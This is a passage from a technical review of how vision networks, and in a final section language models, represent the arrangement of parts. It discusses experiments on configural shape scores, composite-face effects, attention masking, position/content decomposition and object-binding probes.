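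Finally, neurons might represent the arrangement of parts through the timing of their activity. Waidmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurons in the anterior inferotemporal cortex signalled the arrangement of facial parts by firing in synchrony, rather than by firing more. An analysis of each neuron's firing rate would miss this synchrony. Standard artificial vision networks have no equivalent of this timing, because each unit produces a single number for each image.

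## Behavioural tests of vision networks

The first question is whether vision networks have any holistic representations for unit-by-unit decomposition to miss. If a network recognised objects from small local details, wherever they appeared, a list of detectors for those details would be a complete description. For several years, most of the evidence suggested that vision networks had no holistic representations.

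### Recognition from local details

BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, show how well a network can classify images without using the arrangement of their parts. A BagNet processes an image through small windows, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and computes how strongly the contents of each window suggest each category. It then averages this evidence over the whole image, so a window's contribution doesn't depend on its position or on what the other windows contain.

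The usual test for such networks is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Doshi and colleagues report that the three BagNets label 41%, 55% and 61% of these photographs correctly. A network can evidently classify much of ImageNet without information about how the parts of an object fit together, although other networks might still use that information.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that convolutional networks encode short stretches of edge and how nearby edges relate, but not the overall shape. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, lists the evidence. The networks classified a teapot with the texture of a golf ball by its texture. They did badly on glass ornaments and on silhouettes of animals, and could not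 classify outline drawings at all.

In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder published a more direct test. They made "Frankensteins" by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half left to right and rejoining the halves. This kept most of the local outline but broke the overall shape. *MindSet* (Biscione, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that people recognised far fewer Frankensteins than intact silhouettes, while networks did about equally well with both. York University's *Study* (2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more like brains did not help. Elder suspected that networks would need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

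The Frankenstein result shows that the local outline was enough for these networks. They may still have had information about the whole shape, because a network with both could rely on the local outline when the whole shape was wrong. Doshi and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

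### Two animals from the same pieces

The wolf and elephant pictures remove the local shortcut because both contain the same sixteen squares, called "pieces" here to distinguish them from the much smaller patches that a vision transformer works on. Doshi and colleagues made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt.

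At each step, the generator estimated the noise in the current picture with a prompt asking for a painting of a wolf, and in a copy with its pieces rearranged with a prompt asking for an elephant. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first, and used the total to remove noise from the picture. Each step therefore pushed the same pieces towards a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. All the prompts specified black paint on a grey background to keep the texture uniform.

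The pictures show nine kinds of animal: bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves. A network earns credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With N pairs, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

CSS = (1/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

where cᵢ is 1 if both answers for pair i are right and 0 otherwise. Someone who guessed at random would get each picture right one time in nine, and both right one time in 81, so the chance level is about 1.2%.

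A network that completely ignored the arrangement would score zero, because it would name at most one picture in each pair correctly, though it could still be right about up to half of all the pictures. Doshi and colleagues report that even networks with poor scores can classify single pictures from the set, so the unusual painting style probably doesn't explain their poor scores.

A network might take a shortcut by using the junctions between neighbouring pieces, since rearranging the pieces creates new junctions. The visible material also differed slightly between the two pictures. The researchers cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels across, which trimmed a strip from the outer pieces, and different pieces are on the outside in each picture. BagNets provide a good check on both problems, because their windows can cover the junctions and would register any missing strips. They scored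 between 1.4% and 5.5%, so these local clues help little.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. They used 72 pairs, so each percentage can be converted back into a number of pairs.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
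| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |

The last three are vision transformers. The supervised one learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 learned without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with text. SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs as the supervised network, although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The highest-scoring networks scored close to the people who took the same test. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 16.7%.

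With 72 pairs, each pair changes a network's score by 1.4 percentage points. If the pairs are treated as a random sample of all those the method could produce, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 35% for the supervised transformer and about 67% to 86% for SigLIP. Those two networks clearly differ, but a difference of a few points between other networks could easily be luck. The researchers later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking is reliable for pictures made by this generator. Testing more of them cannot show whether the ranking would hold for other pictures.

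*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work by saying that supervised networks "fail" the test. That seems too strong for a network that solved 17 pairs when guessing would be expected to solve fewer than one. The network has some, though limited, sensitivity to arrangement.

The cause of this difference is less clear. Doshi and colleagues mainly credit training that forces a network's representation of a part to agree with its representation of the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns by matching its output for a small crop to a second network's output for a larger view of the same image. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because captions describe the whole picture. But SigLIP and the supervised transformer were trained on different images and in different ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

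How a transformer encodes position also matters. The standard supervised ViT-B/16, which adds a learned code for each absolute position in the image, scored 23.6%. Five variants that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 39% and 53%. These were also supervised, so a network can do much better on this test without being trained on captions or unlabelled images.

### Shape bias and sparse activations

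Researchers more often measure a network's use of shape with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People classify these pictures by shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 classifies 70–80% of them by texture. This measure, called shape bias, is relative, so a network's score can rise because it gets worse at using texture.

Across the 86 networks, shape bias and CSS had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues also compared networks given three treatments known to increase shape bias. One repaints the training images in random styles, so that texture no longer indicates the category. Another trains the network on images altered to fool it. The third makes activations sparser by letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. All three raised shape bias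 considerably but raised CSS little or not at all.

An earlier measure gave similar results. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) uses an index, with a maximum of 1, that is high when a layer's activations stay similar if an image is moved, rotated or resized, but change if the image is cut into squares and shuffled. Training ResNet-50 on repainted images raised its shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81, but its index score only from 0.242 to 0.250. Sparse activations raised shape bias by 0.47 and lowered the index score by 0.05. Index scores were low to modest across all 92 networks, but only seven were vision transformers, the type that later did best on the wolf and elephant test.

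Making networks sparser, so that fewer units are active, did not push them towards units for whole objects in the 2025 tests. The networks tested were versions of two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Sparse autoencoders also rely on sparsity, but they make a description of the activations sparse and leave the network itself unchanged. These experiments therefore don't show whether a sparse autoencoder's atoms would capture arrangement in a network that already uses arrangement.

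CSS also predicted some other abilities better than shape bias did. It correlated more strongly with resistance to image noise (0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias) and with relying on the object instead of the background (0.76, compared with 0.32). Using arrangement may make networks more robust, but the 86 networks differ in too many other ways for these correlations to establish that.

### From a correct label to a direction

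For most of these networks, the researchers used a linear classifier with one readout for each ImageNet category. They took the highest score among the categories that belong to each animal (seven for wolves and three for elephants) and chose the animal with the highest result. For SigLIP, they compared the image's activations with a list of numbers computed from each animal's name, which again amounts to one weighted sum per animal.

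Suppose a network gets both pictures right. Let w be the wolf score that won for the wolf picture, and e the elephant score that won for the elephant picture. Then e − w is negative for the wolf picture and positive for the elephant picture. Since e − w is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, a single direction separates the two pictures.

That alone would be trivial, since some direction separates any two pictures that produce different activations. The result means something because nobody chose the directions to fit these pictures. The classifiers had learned their weights from ordinary photographs, and SigLIP's came from text. A high CSS is therefore good evidence that the network makes the result of a configural computation available as a direction, at least near its output. (The DINOv2 classifier reads its last four layers together, so there the direction runs through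 their combined activations.)

A low score is weaker evidence, because the layer might still contain information about arrangement that a classifier trained on ImageNet gives little weight, since local details are usually enough. Fitting a new linear readout to some of the pairs and testing it on others could show whether the layer contains it.

Neither result shows how the network computed its answer. The network could have added up the outputs of location-specific detectors, or the parts could have interacted.

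Doshi and colleagues write that only "genuinely holistic integration" can produce a high score. This is true in their broad sense of "holistic", but it does not establish that the parts interact. The BagNet results don't establish this either, because BagNets average over the whole image and so discard the position of each detail, in addition to being unable to combine distant details. A better control would keep the small windows but give each location its own weights. If that control also scored near zero, the case for interaction would be much stronger. The researchers also blocked attention between distant patches inside the networks, which tests more directly how the networks reach their answers.

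### The composite test on networks

Results from silhouettes may not apply to faces. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* distinguishes the outline of an object from the arrangement of parts inside a face. People use the positions of the eyes and mouth to help tell faces apart, but the positions of the windows hardly matter for recognising a house. A network that learns to recognise individuals may therefore need information about the positions of parts that a network trained on ImageNet can ignore.

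In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) gave the composite test to three copies of VGG-16, using faces and abstract line patterns. One copy had learned to classify 423 categories of object, another had learned to identify 1,714 people, and the third was untrained. Twenty-nine people took the test with the same images and showed a composite effect of similar size for faces and line patterns.

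The researchers took two images with the same top half and different bottom halves, and measured how similar the activations were in each layer, rather than requiring the networks to output "same" or "different". The measure was the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. If the network combines the halves, aligned images should produce less similar activations than misaligned ones.

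The effect for faces appeared only in the face-trained network. It was strongest in later layers and disappeared when the faces were upside down. The effect for line patterns appeared in both trained networks, started in earlier layers, and persisted when the patterns were upside down. The untrained network showed neither effect. Akbari and Dobs conclude that the networks process faces and line patterns holistically by different mechanisms, and suggest that people may do the same.

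The differences between layers and between kinds of training are informative, and behavioural tests alone could not have revealed them. But the measure isolates interaction no better than the human version does. Suppose the shared top half adds 1 to one unit, and the two bottom halves each add b to a different unit. The cosine is then 1/(1 + b²). If b is 0.5 when the halves are aligned, the similarity is 0.80. If misalignment weakens the bottom half's effect and b falls to 0.25, the similarity rises to 0.94. This would count as a composite effect, even though each bottom half's contribution does not depend on which top half it is paired with.

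A face-trained network could well behave like this, because it has learned the usual position and orientation of mouths. To test this, researchers could fit the additive model to each unit's responses to all four pairings of two top halves with two bottom halves. With an artificial network, each test would need only these four images and no repeated trials, since the same image always produces the same activations.

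### When training favours arrangement

Classifying ImageNet images may simply require little use of arrangement. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, trained networks on patterns of handwritten letters so that they could control which clues were available. In the local task, each class had its own set of letters, but all classes shared one arrangement. In the configural task, all classes had the same letters, each in a different arrangement. Each task had 24 classes.

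A network received one pattern, rotated or resized, and had to pick the pattern of the same class from four options. The test classes had not appeared in training. Networks learned both tasks. Those trained on only four classes did poorly on the configural task, but performance quickly rose to its maximum as the number of classes grew, even though the total number of training images stayed the same.

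Jang and colleagues then replaced the letters with ones the networks had not seen in training. Accuracy dropped sharply on the local task but did not change on the configural one. The networks had evidently learned something about how the letters were arranged that did not depend on which letters were used. A list of detectors for particular letters in particular places would not explain that ability.

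In a third task, classes differed in both their letters and their arrangement, so a network could succeed by using either clue. When tested with only one clue, the networks did much better with arrangement than with letters. This was true of networks with and without feedback connections. The researchers argue that arrangement is a more dependable clue when objects appear at different angles and sizes. They report similar results for photographs of faces.

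This result is the opposite of Baker and Elder's, but the two are compatible. On ImageNet, a patch of fur can be enough to identify an animal. In the letter patterns, two classes might share three of their four letters, so the local difference could be a single letter, while the difference in arrangement was more obvious. The experiment shows that ordinary networks can learn to rely more on arrangement than on local clues. How often they do so in practice depends on the images and the task.

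For each unit they examined in a ResNet-50, Jang and colleagues also found the twenty images from the third task that activated it most, and checked whether those images shared their letters or their arrangement. Units in early layers tended to favour letters, and those in later layers arrangement. So a single unit in a trained network can carry information about arrangement. But the twenty strongest responses are a narrow sample of a unit's responses, and a shared arrangement among those images does not show whether the letters interact.

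### A single unit with a large template

*Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* (Tan and Poggio, 2016) presents a model in which the cause of the holistic effects is known exactly. Its first two layers detect edges at various angles. Each unit in the third layer compares part of the image with a stored template, a piece of one of 50 training faces. Each of the 1,000 units in the final layer outputs the best match to its own template at any position and size.

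The researchers changed only the size of the templates. Small templates were about the size of an eye or a nose, while large ones each covered several parts of the face but only 39% of its area. With large templates, the model showed the composite effect, a strong inversion effect and an advantage for recognising parts in whole faces. With small ones, the composite effect disappeared and the other two were significantly weaker. Together, the small templates still covered the whole face, with a combined area more than 40 times that of the face.

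Even one unit with a large template produced the composite effect by itself. The way the model compares images with templates explains how this is possible. A third-layer unit's response is

r = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between the template and the image, and σ sets how quickly the response falls as the match gets worse. If a template covers a nose and a mouth, d² is the sum of a squared distance for the nose and another for the mouth. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the response is the nose's match multiplied by the mouth's match.

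Suppose a perfect match counts as 1 and another person's nose or mouth counts as 0.5. With the right mouth, switching to the wrong nose lowers the response from 1 to 0.5. With the wrong mouth, the same switch lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.25. The effect of the nose depends on the mouth, so this single unit is holistic. The mouth would not affect a unit whose template covers only the nose.

The product may also explain why misaligned halves interfere less. When the halves are aligned, a template that spans both may match one bottom half well and the other badly, so two faces with the same top half produce quite different responses. When the bottom half is shifted sideways, neither face matches the template well. Both responses are low and therefore similar, so the model is more likely to treat the top halves as the same.

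This interaction is mild and would disappear on a logarithmic scale. The label "this nose with this mouth" and the rule for multiplying the matches fully explain the unit's response, apart from the search over positions and sizes. Unit-by-unit decomposition can therefore capture holistic processing if it allows labels for combinations of parts. The small templates show that listing the parts separately would not be enough, even if the list covered the whole face many times.

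*A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* (Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues, 2016) also reports a composite effect. Its model uses the same kind of edge detectors and templates in its first four layers, so the result is not fully independent support. In both models, the templates are copies of pieces of faces, and the designers chose the size of the pieces. The units of a network such as SigLIP get their weights from training, and we can't tell from the network's answers to the wolf and the elephant whether any of its units multiply their parts in this way.

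## Interventions inside vision networks

DINOv2 could recognize both the wolf and the elephant by adding up the outputs of place-specific detectors in its class token, or its patches could affect one another during processing. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing something inside the trained network, such as which patches exchange information, and rerunning the same pictures.

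### Blocking exchanges between distant patches

DINOv2-B/14 has twelve blocks, each with an attention step. In that step, each patch receives a weighted average of information from all patches, including itself, with weights that add up to one. Doshi and colleagues restricted these weights in one block at a time and left the other eleven unchanged.

They used two kinds of mask. The first let a patch draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, counting steps horizontally and vertically. The second let it draw only on patches further away. The class token could still draw on every patch. For a patch away from the edge of the 16-by-16 grid, the masks leave very different numbers of patches available:

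| Mask | Radius of one step | Radius of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby patches only | 5 | 13 |
| Distant patches only | 251 | 243 |

The researchers then measured CSS again, along with the cosine similarity between the masked network's class token and the original network's. When patches could use information only from their neighbours, both measures fell sharply in the middle blocks and much less in the early and late ones. Neither measure changed much in any block when patches were limited to distant patches instead.

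Each of the sixteen pieces in these pictures is about four and a half patches wide, and the larger window is at most five patches across, so a patch in a masked block could receive information from little more than one piece. If the network had processed its patches separately and combined them only in the class token, the mask would have made no difference. The fall in CSS is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on exchanges between distant patches. It is weaker evidence that the parts interact, because patches could also pass on information that later layers add up.

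Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchanges between patches more than two apart are necessary and sufficient. Sufficiency holds only for a single block, since nearby patches could still exchange information in the other eleven. The mask that blocks distant exchanges cuts each patch off from about 95% of the patches, while the one that blocks nearby exchanges cuts off about 5%, so the results might partly reflect the number of patches lost rather than their distance. Letting each patch draw on thirteen patches chosen at random would help separate these effects.

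Masking also makes the network operate in a way it never did in training. Suppose a patch normally gives 2% of its attention to each of the five patches in the smaller window and spreads the other 90% over the rest of the picture. With the distant patches blocked, the five weights must add up to 100%, so each rises to 20%. Later blocks then receive the same local information at ten times its usual strength. Some of the fall in CSS could come from this distortion rather than the missing information. Masking did little harm in the early and late blocks, so it is not always destructive, but it would distort the middle blocks more if their attention normally spread more widely.

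Masking one block can also understate what that block does, because other blocks may make up for the loss. The researchers therefore masked all the blocks before or after a chosen point in four sizes of DINOv2. The class token changed most steeply as the masked range expanded to include the middle blocks, which supports the single-block result.

The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on exchanges between distant patches. Its CSS was lower to begin with and so had less room to fall, but masking also changed its class token less. This fits the idea that the network uses arrangement less because its patches use less distant context.

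In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches. They hid part of a dart shape so that it could be completed with either an inward or an outward bend. The network favoured the outward bend, which makes the whole shape convex. They then scaled down a single attention head without blocking it entirely. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a transformer block. This change shifted the balance towards the inward bend suggested by the local edges. One component can therefore influence how a network resolves a conflict between local evidence and overall shape, although the choice only became clear in later layers.

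### From shared pieces to shared categories

Doshi and colleagues could not use attention masks on convolutional networks, so they also compared activations without changing anything inside the network. They used three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind: the same pieces but different animals, different pieces and different animals, and different pieces but the same animal.

EVA-CLIP G/14, a transformer trained with captions, scored 77.8% on CSS. Its early layers represented pictures with the same pieces most similarly. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal became more similar than unrelated pictures, and in later layers they became more similar than pictures with the same pieces. By the end of the network, sharing pieces made no difference. In the low-scoring ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than sharing a category all the way to the final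 layer.

Networks with a higher CSS tended to show a smaller effect of shared pieces in the last layer (correlation −0.70) and a larger effect of shared category (0.80). These correlations are not very surprising, because a network can hardly classify both animals in a pair correctly if its last layer represents the two pictures as nearly identical. The change halfway through EVA-CLIP is more informative, because it suggests that arrangement starts to dominate at roughly the depth where masking did the most damage in DINOv2.

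### Separating position from content

To use arrangement, a network needs to keep track of both what is in a patch and where the patch is. In a 2026 conference abstract, Doshi and colleagues report that networks with a high CSS keep the layout of positions intact into deeper layers, while distant patches change the content of each patch. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out a method for separating the two in full. It splits each patch's activations into three parts:

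activation = layer average + position part + content part

The position part is the average activation at that place over many images, minus the layer average. The content part is what remains of the activation after subtracting the layer average and the position part. If a unit averages 5 over all images and places, averages 7 in the top left corner, and gives 10 there for one image, its position part is 2 and its content part is 3.

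The study applied this split to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in DINOv2-B/14 and the supervised ViT-B/16. In DINOv2, the position parts of neighbouring patches stayed close together in every layer, so the patches formed roughly a flat grid. In the supervised network, the grid had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer. The content parts changed steadily with depth in DINOv2 but stayed similar from early to late layers in the supervised network. The paper suggests that the supervised network may slightly sharpen its representation of an eye, while DINOv2 represents the eye as part of a face.

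This account is plausible, but "content" is a misleading name for the remainder. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for fur at the top of a picture or feathers at the bottom, and −1 for feathers at the top or fur at the bottom. If fur and feathers are equally common in both places, the unit averages zero at each position, so its whole response counts as content, even though it depends just as much on position. Because the split is additive, it puts every interaction between what is shown and where into the content part. The paper's linear probes found no positional information there, but the subtraction removes the kind of signal a linear probe could find.

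The comparison also covers only two networks, which learned from different images and in different ways. The study did not test whether flattening the grid in DINOv2 would lower CSS, so the grid could accompany good use of arrangement without causing it.

Copying activations from one run into another can test where a network builds up its spatial structure. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on two supervised transformers, using 512 images. The researchers ran each image through the network twice, once with the patches in normal order and once with their positions scrambled, and copied the output of one attention or MLP step from the normal run into the scrambled one. They traced the structure to the first MLP step in the network with a code for each absolute position, and to attention steps in several blocks in the network with rotary codes,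 which represent relative position. Transformers with rotary codes were also among those that did better on the wolf and elephant test.

In the same experiment, copying the attention output of a late block restored 97–100% of the lost accuracy but little of the spatial structure. The copied output presumably already carried most of the information needed for the answer. Restoring accuracy is therefore poor evidence of where the network computes the spatial arrangement.

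### A new nose changes the other patches

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) describe a more direct test of context in another conference abstract, *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*. They changed only the nose in a picture of a face. Because a new nose changes the activations of its own patches, they looked at the neighbouring patches, whose pixels had not changed. Those patches shifted the identity that the network represented in transformers trained on faces, but not in transformers trained on objects.

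The shift was much smaller when the faces were upside down. This fits the researchers' other result, that four face-trained networks had more trouble with inverted faces and three networks without face training did not. But inverted faces are unlike the training images, so any change to them might affect identity less. Comparing the shift in the neighbouring patches with the shift in the nose patches, for both orientations, would show whether inversion affects context in particular. The abstract gives no figures for either shift.

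This finding matters for unit-by-unit decomposition because a patch's activations come to include information from other patches. A researcher might label a sparse autoencoder atom "eye" because it is active at the patch containing an eye, when it is responding to information that came from the nose and is stored at the eye's patch.

The mixing could still be additive. Attention might copy some information about the nose into the eye patches, which would then hold "these eyes" and "that nose nearby" as two separate directions. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same change of nose alters the eye patches in the same way, whatever the eyes.

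The position a vision network encodes for an object can also depend on the other objects in the image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that feed the output of a vision transformer into a language model. The researchers swapped the vision outputs corresponding to coloured squares, in a test where the model would give one answer if it used the squares' coordinates and another if it used their order. Both answers became substantially more likely than would be expected if the outputs carried only one kind of position. A square's place in the order depends on the other squares, since adding a square to the left of the first can make that square second without changing its pixels.

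### Arrangement in the weights

A network can also store an arrangement of parts in the connections between its units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential essay on this approach, examined a car detector in Inception v1. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The connections into the car detector favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. A researcher who knows what the earlier units detect can therefore read the layout of a car from the weights.

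A simplified version shows how much such a description can explain. In it, windows at the top and wheels at the bottom each add 1, either part in the wrong half subtracts 1, and the unit subtracts another 1 before applying a ReLU.

| Picture | Sum before the ReLU | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Windows at the top, no wheels | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Wheels at the bottom, no windows | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
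| Wheels above windows | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |

The unit responds to how parts are arranged, and it is also holistic, because wheels raise its response only when there are windows above them. Yet two part detectors, their weights and one constant explain it completely. The labels "window", "wheel" and "car" would not be enough on their own, because they leave out the layout.

The same network has a more elaborate circuit for dogs' heads. Over three layers, separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later units respond to both orientations. A unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side, although Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout wherever they appeared.

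The researchers tested such a reading for another family of units, which detect curves, by setting all the weights by hand according to their explanation. The hand-set version behaved much like the original. They had not yet edited the weights of the dog circuit to test their account of it. A circuit that encodes arrangement may also have little influence on the network's final answer. ImageNet networks recognised about as many of Baker and Elder's broken silhouettes as intact ones, although some of those networks may well have had units like the car detector.

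Superposition makes the connections between units harder to interpret. In the layer after the car detector, Inception v1 spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. If two connected units each have five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Finding directions that are easier to interpret than units would help, as long as researchers could also work out the weights between those directions.

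Attention poses a further problem, because a transformer computes the weights between patches afresh for every picture. What stays fixed is the rule for computing them. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* breaks this rule into pairs of directions. Before the conversion to weights that add up to one, and apart from a constant scale, the score that patch p gives patch q is

score = σ₁(u₁·p)(v₁·q) + σ₂(u₂·p)(v₂·q) + …

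Each term multiplies a reading from one patch by a reading from the other, and σ sets the strength of the pair. For example, u₁ might respond to eyes and v₁ to heads, so that eye patches attend to head patches. Explaining attention therefore requires listing the pairs of directions and their strengths, as well as the directions themselves.

DINOv2-B/14 has 9,216 such pairs, 64 for each of the twelve heads in each of the twelve blocks. Many specialise in content, position or both, which may make them easier to label. But DINOv2 spreads its content-based exchanges over many pairs, so a short list may miss much of that activity. The method also measures how much each pair contributes to the scores, not how much it affects the final answer.

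### Whether two patches belong to one object

Some relations between patches may not correspond to a direction in either patch. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether the activations of two patches, x and y, reveal that the patches belong to the same object. They compared several probes, including these two:

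additive score = w·x + w·y + b

quadratic score = (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

Here w is a list of weights, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and b is a constant. Suppose one object's patches carry a tag of +1 and another's carry −1. Checking whether two patches have the same tag is the same problem as matching Anna's eyes with Anna's mouth, so a probe has to multiply the tags instead of adding them.

The quadratic probe did much better than the additive one. On DINOv2-Large it was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". At best, it reached 84.2% on a supervised transformer, 82.9% on CLIP, which learned from captions, and only 76.3% on MAE, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The ability therefore seems to depend on training rather than come automatically with the architecture.

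The probe's success shows that each patch carries information that makes the comparison easy. It doesn't show that the network has already compared the two patches, because the probe itself multiplies the readings from them. Attention scores also multiply readings from two patches, so the next block could make the same comparison. In the middle layers, attention weights rose with the probe's scores, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.20.

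Li and colleagues then changed the part of the activations that their probe used. When they shuffled it among the patches in layer 18, a measure of how well the network's activations could be used to outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they replaced it with the average for each object, the measure rose to 37.0%. Shuffling may have lowered the measure only because it gives patches unusual combinations of activations. Such disruption would not easily explain the improvement from averaging, but the researchers computed the averages using the objects' true outlines, which gave the network part of the answer. They say they have not established a causal link between these tags and performance.

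The tags are also less like object identities than the headline accuracy suggests. When Li and colleagues tested a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly separated the cars from one another, but later layers grouped them together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal also weakens with distance. In DINOv3, a newer network, the probability that the probe linked two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart, so the probe was more likely to classify the distant patches as belonging to different objects.

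Singal regards this decline as close to expected, because nearby patches tend to look alike. Two other findings are more informative: the probability levelled off instead of falling to zero, and the probe often linked separate objects of the same class. Its error rate was 12 to 13 percentage points higher for two objects of the same class than for two of different classes, while a simple measure of similarity between patches showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The network seems to combine local grouping with information about class, which helps it group the parts of one animal but can fail when two similar animals stand side by side.

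### Same and different as directions

Once a network has computed a relation, it can represent that relation as a direction in its activation space. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on simple coloured shapes. In one task, the network had to say whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In a harder one, it had to say whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, so two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs counted as "same". CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

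In CLIP's early layers, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. In the middle layers, they attended to the object to be compared and then, in the harder task, to the other pair. This order matches the steps of the task, but attention patterns alone cannot show that the network uses them to carry out those steps.

The researchers therefore exchanged information between pictures, using linear maps to find one part of the activations for colour and another for shape. When they replaced the colour part for one object with that from another picture and left the shape part alone, the network's answer changed as they predicted. The exchanges worked in the early layers but failed from about the fifth onward. The network appears to keep the two properties apart before it compares the objects, which favours decomposition.

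To test how general the comparison was, Lepori and colleagues gave both objects a colour representation that no real object had. When they made this representation by adding those of two known colours, the network often judged the objects to be the same. Random values failed completely. The network had therefore learned more than a list of matching colours, although its rule didn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

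They also trained a transformer from scratch on the harder task, and it scored 50.1% on new pictures, no better than guessing. Adding a training goal that separated shape from colour raised this only to 54.4%, and adding one that encouraged attention to move from objects to pairs left it at 50.1%. With both goals, the model scored 94.1%, and 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour absent from training. On this task, representing the parts separately was not enough without a way to compare them.

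The researchers trained linear probes to detect whether each pair matched. In CLIP's fifth layer, adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair reliably made the network treat it as a mismatch. Adding the direction for "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect. The network therefore represented the result of comparing whole objects as a direction and used that direction in its processing.

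In deeper layers, the probes could still decode the relation almost perfectly, but adding the same kind of direction no longer reliably changed the network's answer. By then, the network may have used the information or copied it elsewhere. Probing alone would not have revealed this difference. Even in the fifth layer, the direction encodes only the result of the comparison, and Lepori and colleagues left it to future work to identify the attention heads and MLPs that compute it.

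## Experiments on language models

The vision transformers that Lepori and colleagues studied compared two objects and then represented the answer as a direction. Language models are transformers too, and their attention can combine tokens as a vision transformer's combines image patches. Researchers don't have to decide what the parts of a text are, as they do with pictures, because a program called a tokenizer cuts every sentence into tokens from a fixed list before the model receives it. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split into fragments that may have little to do with their meaning. "Unhappiness", for example, might become "un", "h" and "appiness".

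A representation can go beyond the separate tokens in two ways. First, the model may retrieve a stored whole instead of composing it from the tokens. "A piece of cake", meaning "easy", is a good candidate, because neither "piece" nor "cake" means anything similar. Retrieving the phrase whole would be holistic processing, since what "piece" adds to the meaning depends on the words around it. Second, a representation may record which word fills which role. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so only the arrangement shows who was bitten. Roles are configural information, which a model could represent without any interaction between the words.

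In most language models, each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The last token of a word or phrase is the first position with access to all of it, so researchers usually look there for a representation of the whole word or phrase.

### From tokens to words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words inside the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last, so a token such as "ing" ended about as many nonwords as words. Adding up a separate contribution from each token could not reliably distinguish words from nonwords, because the contributions would have about the same average in both groups.

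The researchers then classified new items by comparing the activations at their last token with those of known words and nonwords. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. To check whether this result only reflected how often certain tokens occur together, they repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61%. This control is slightly unfair, because the second-to-last token has fewer tokens before it and so less evidence of any kind.

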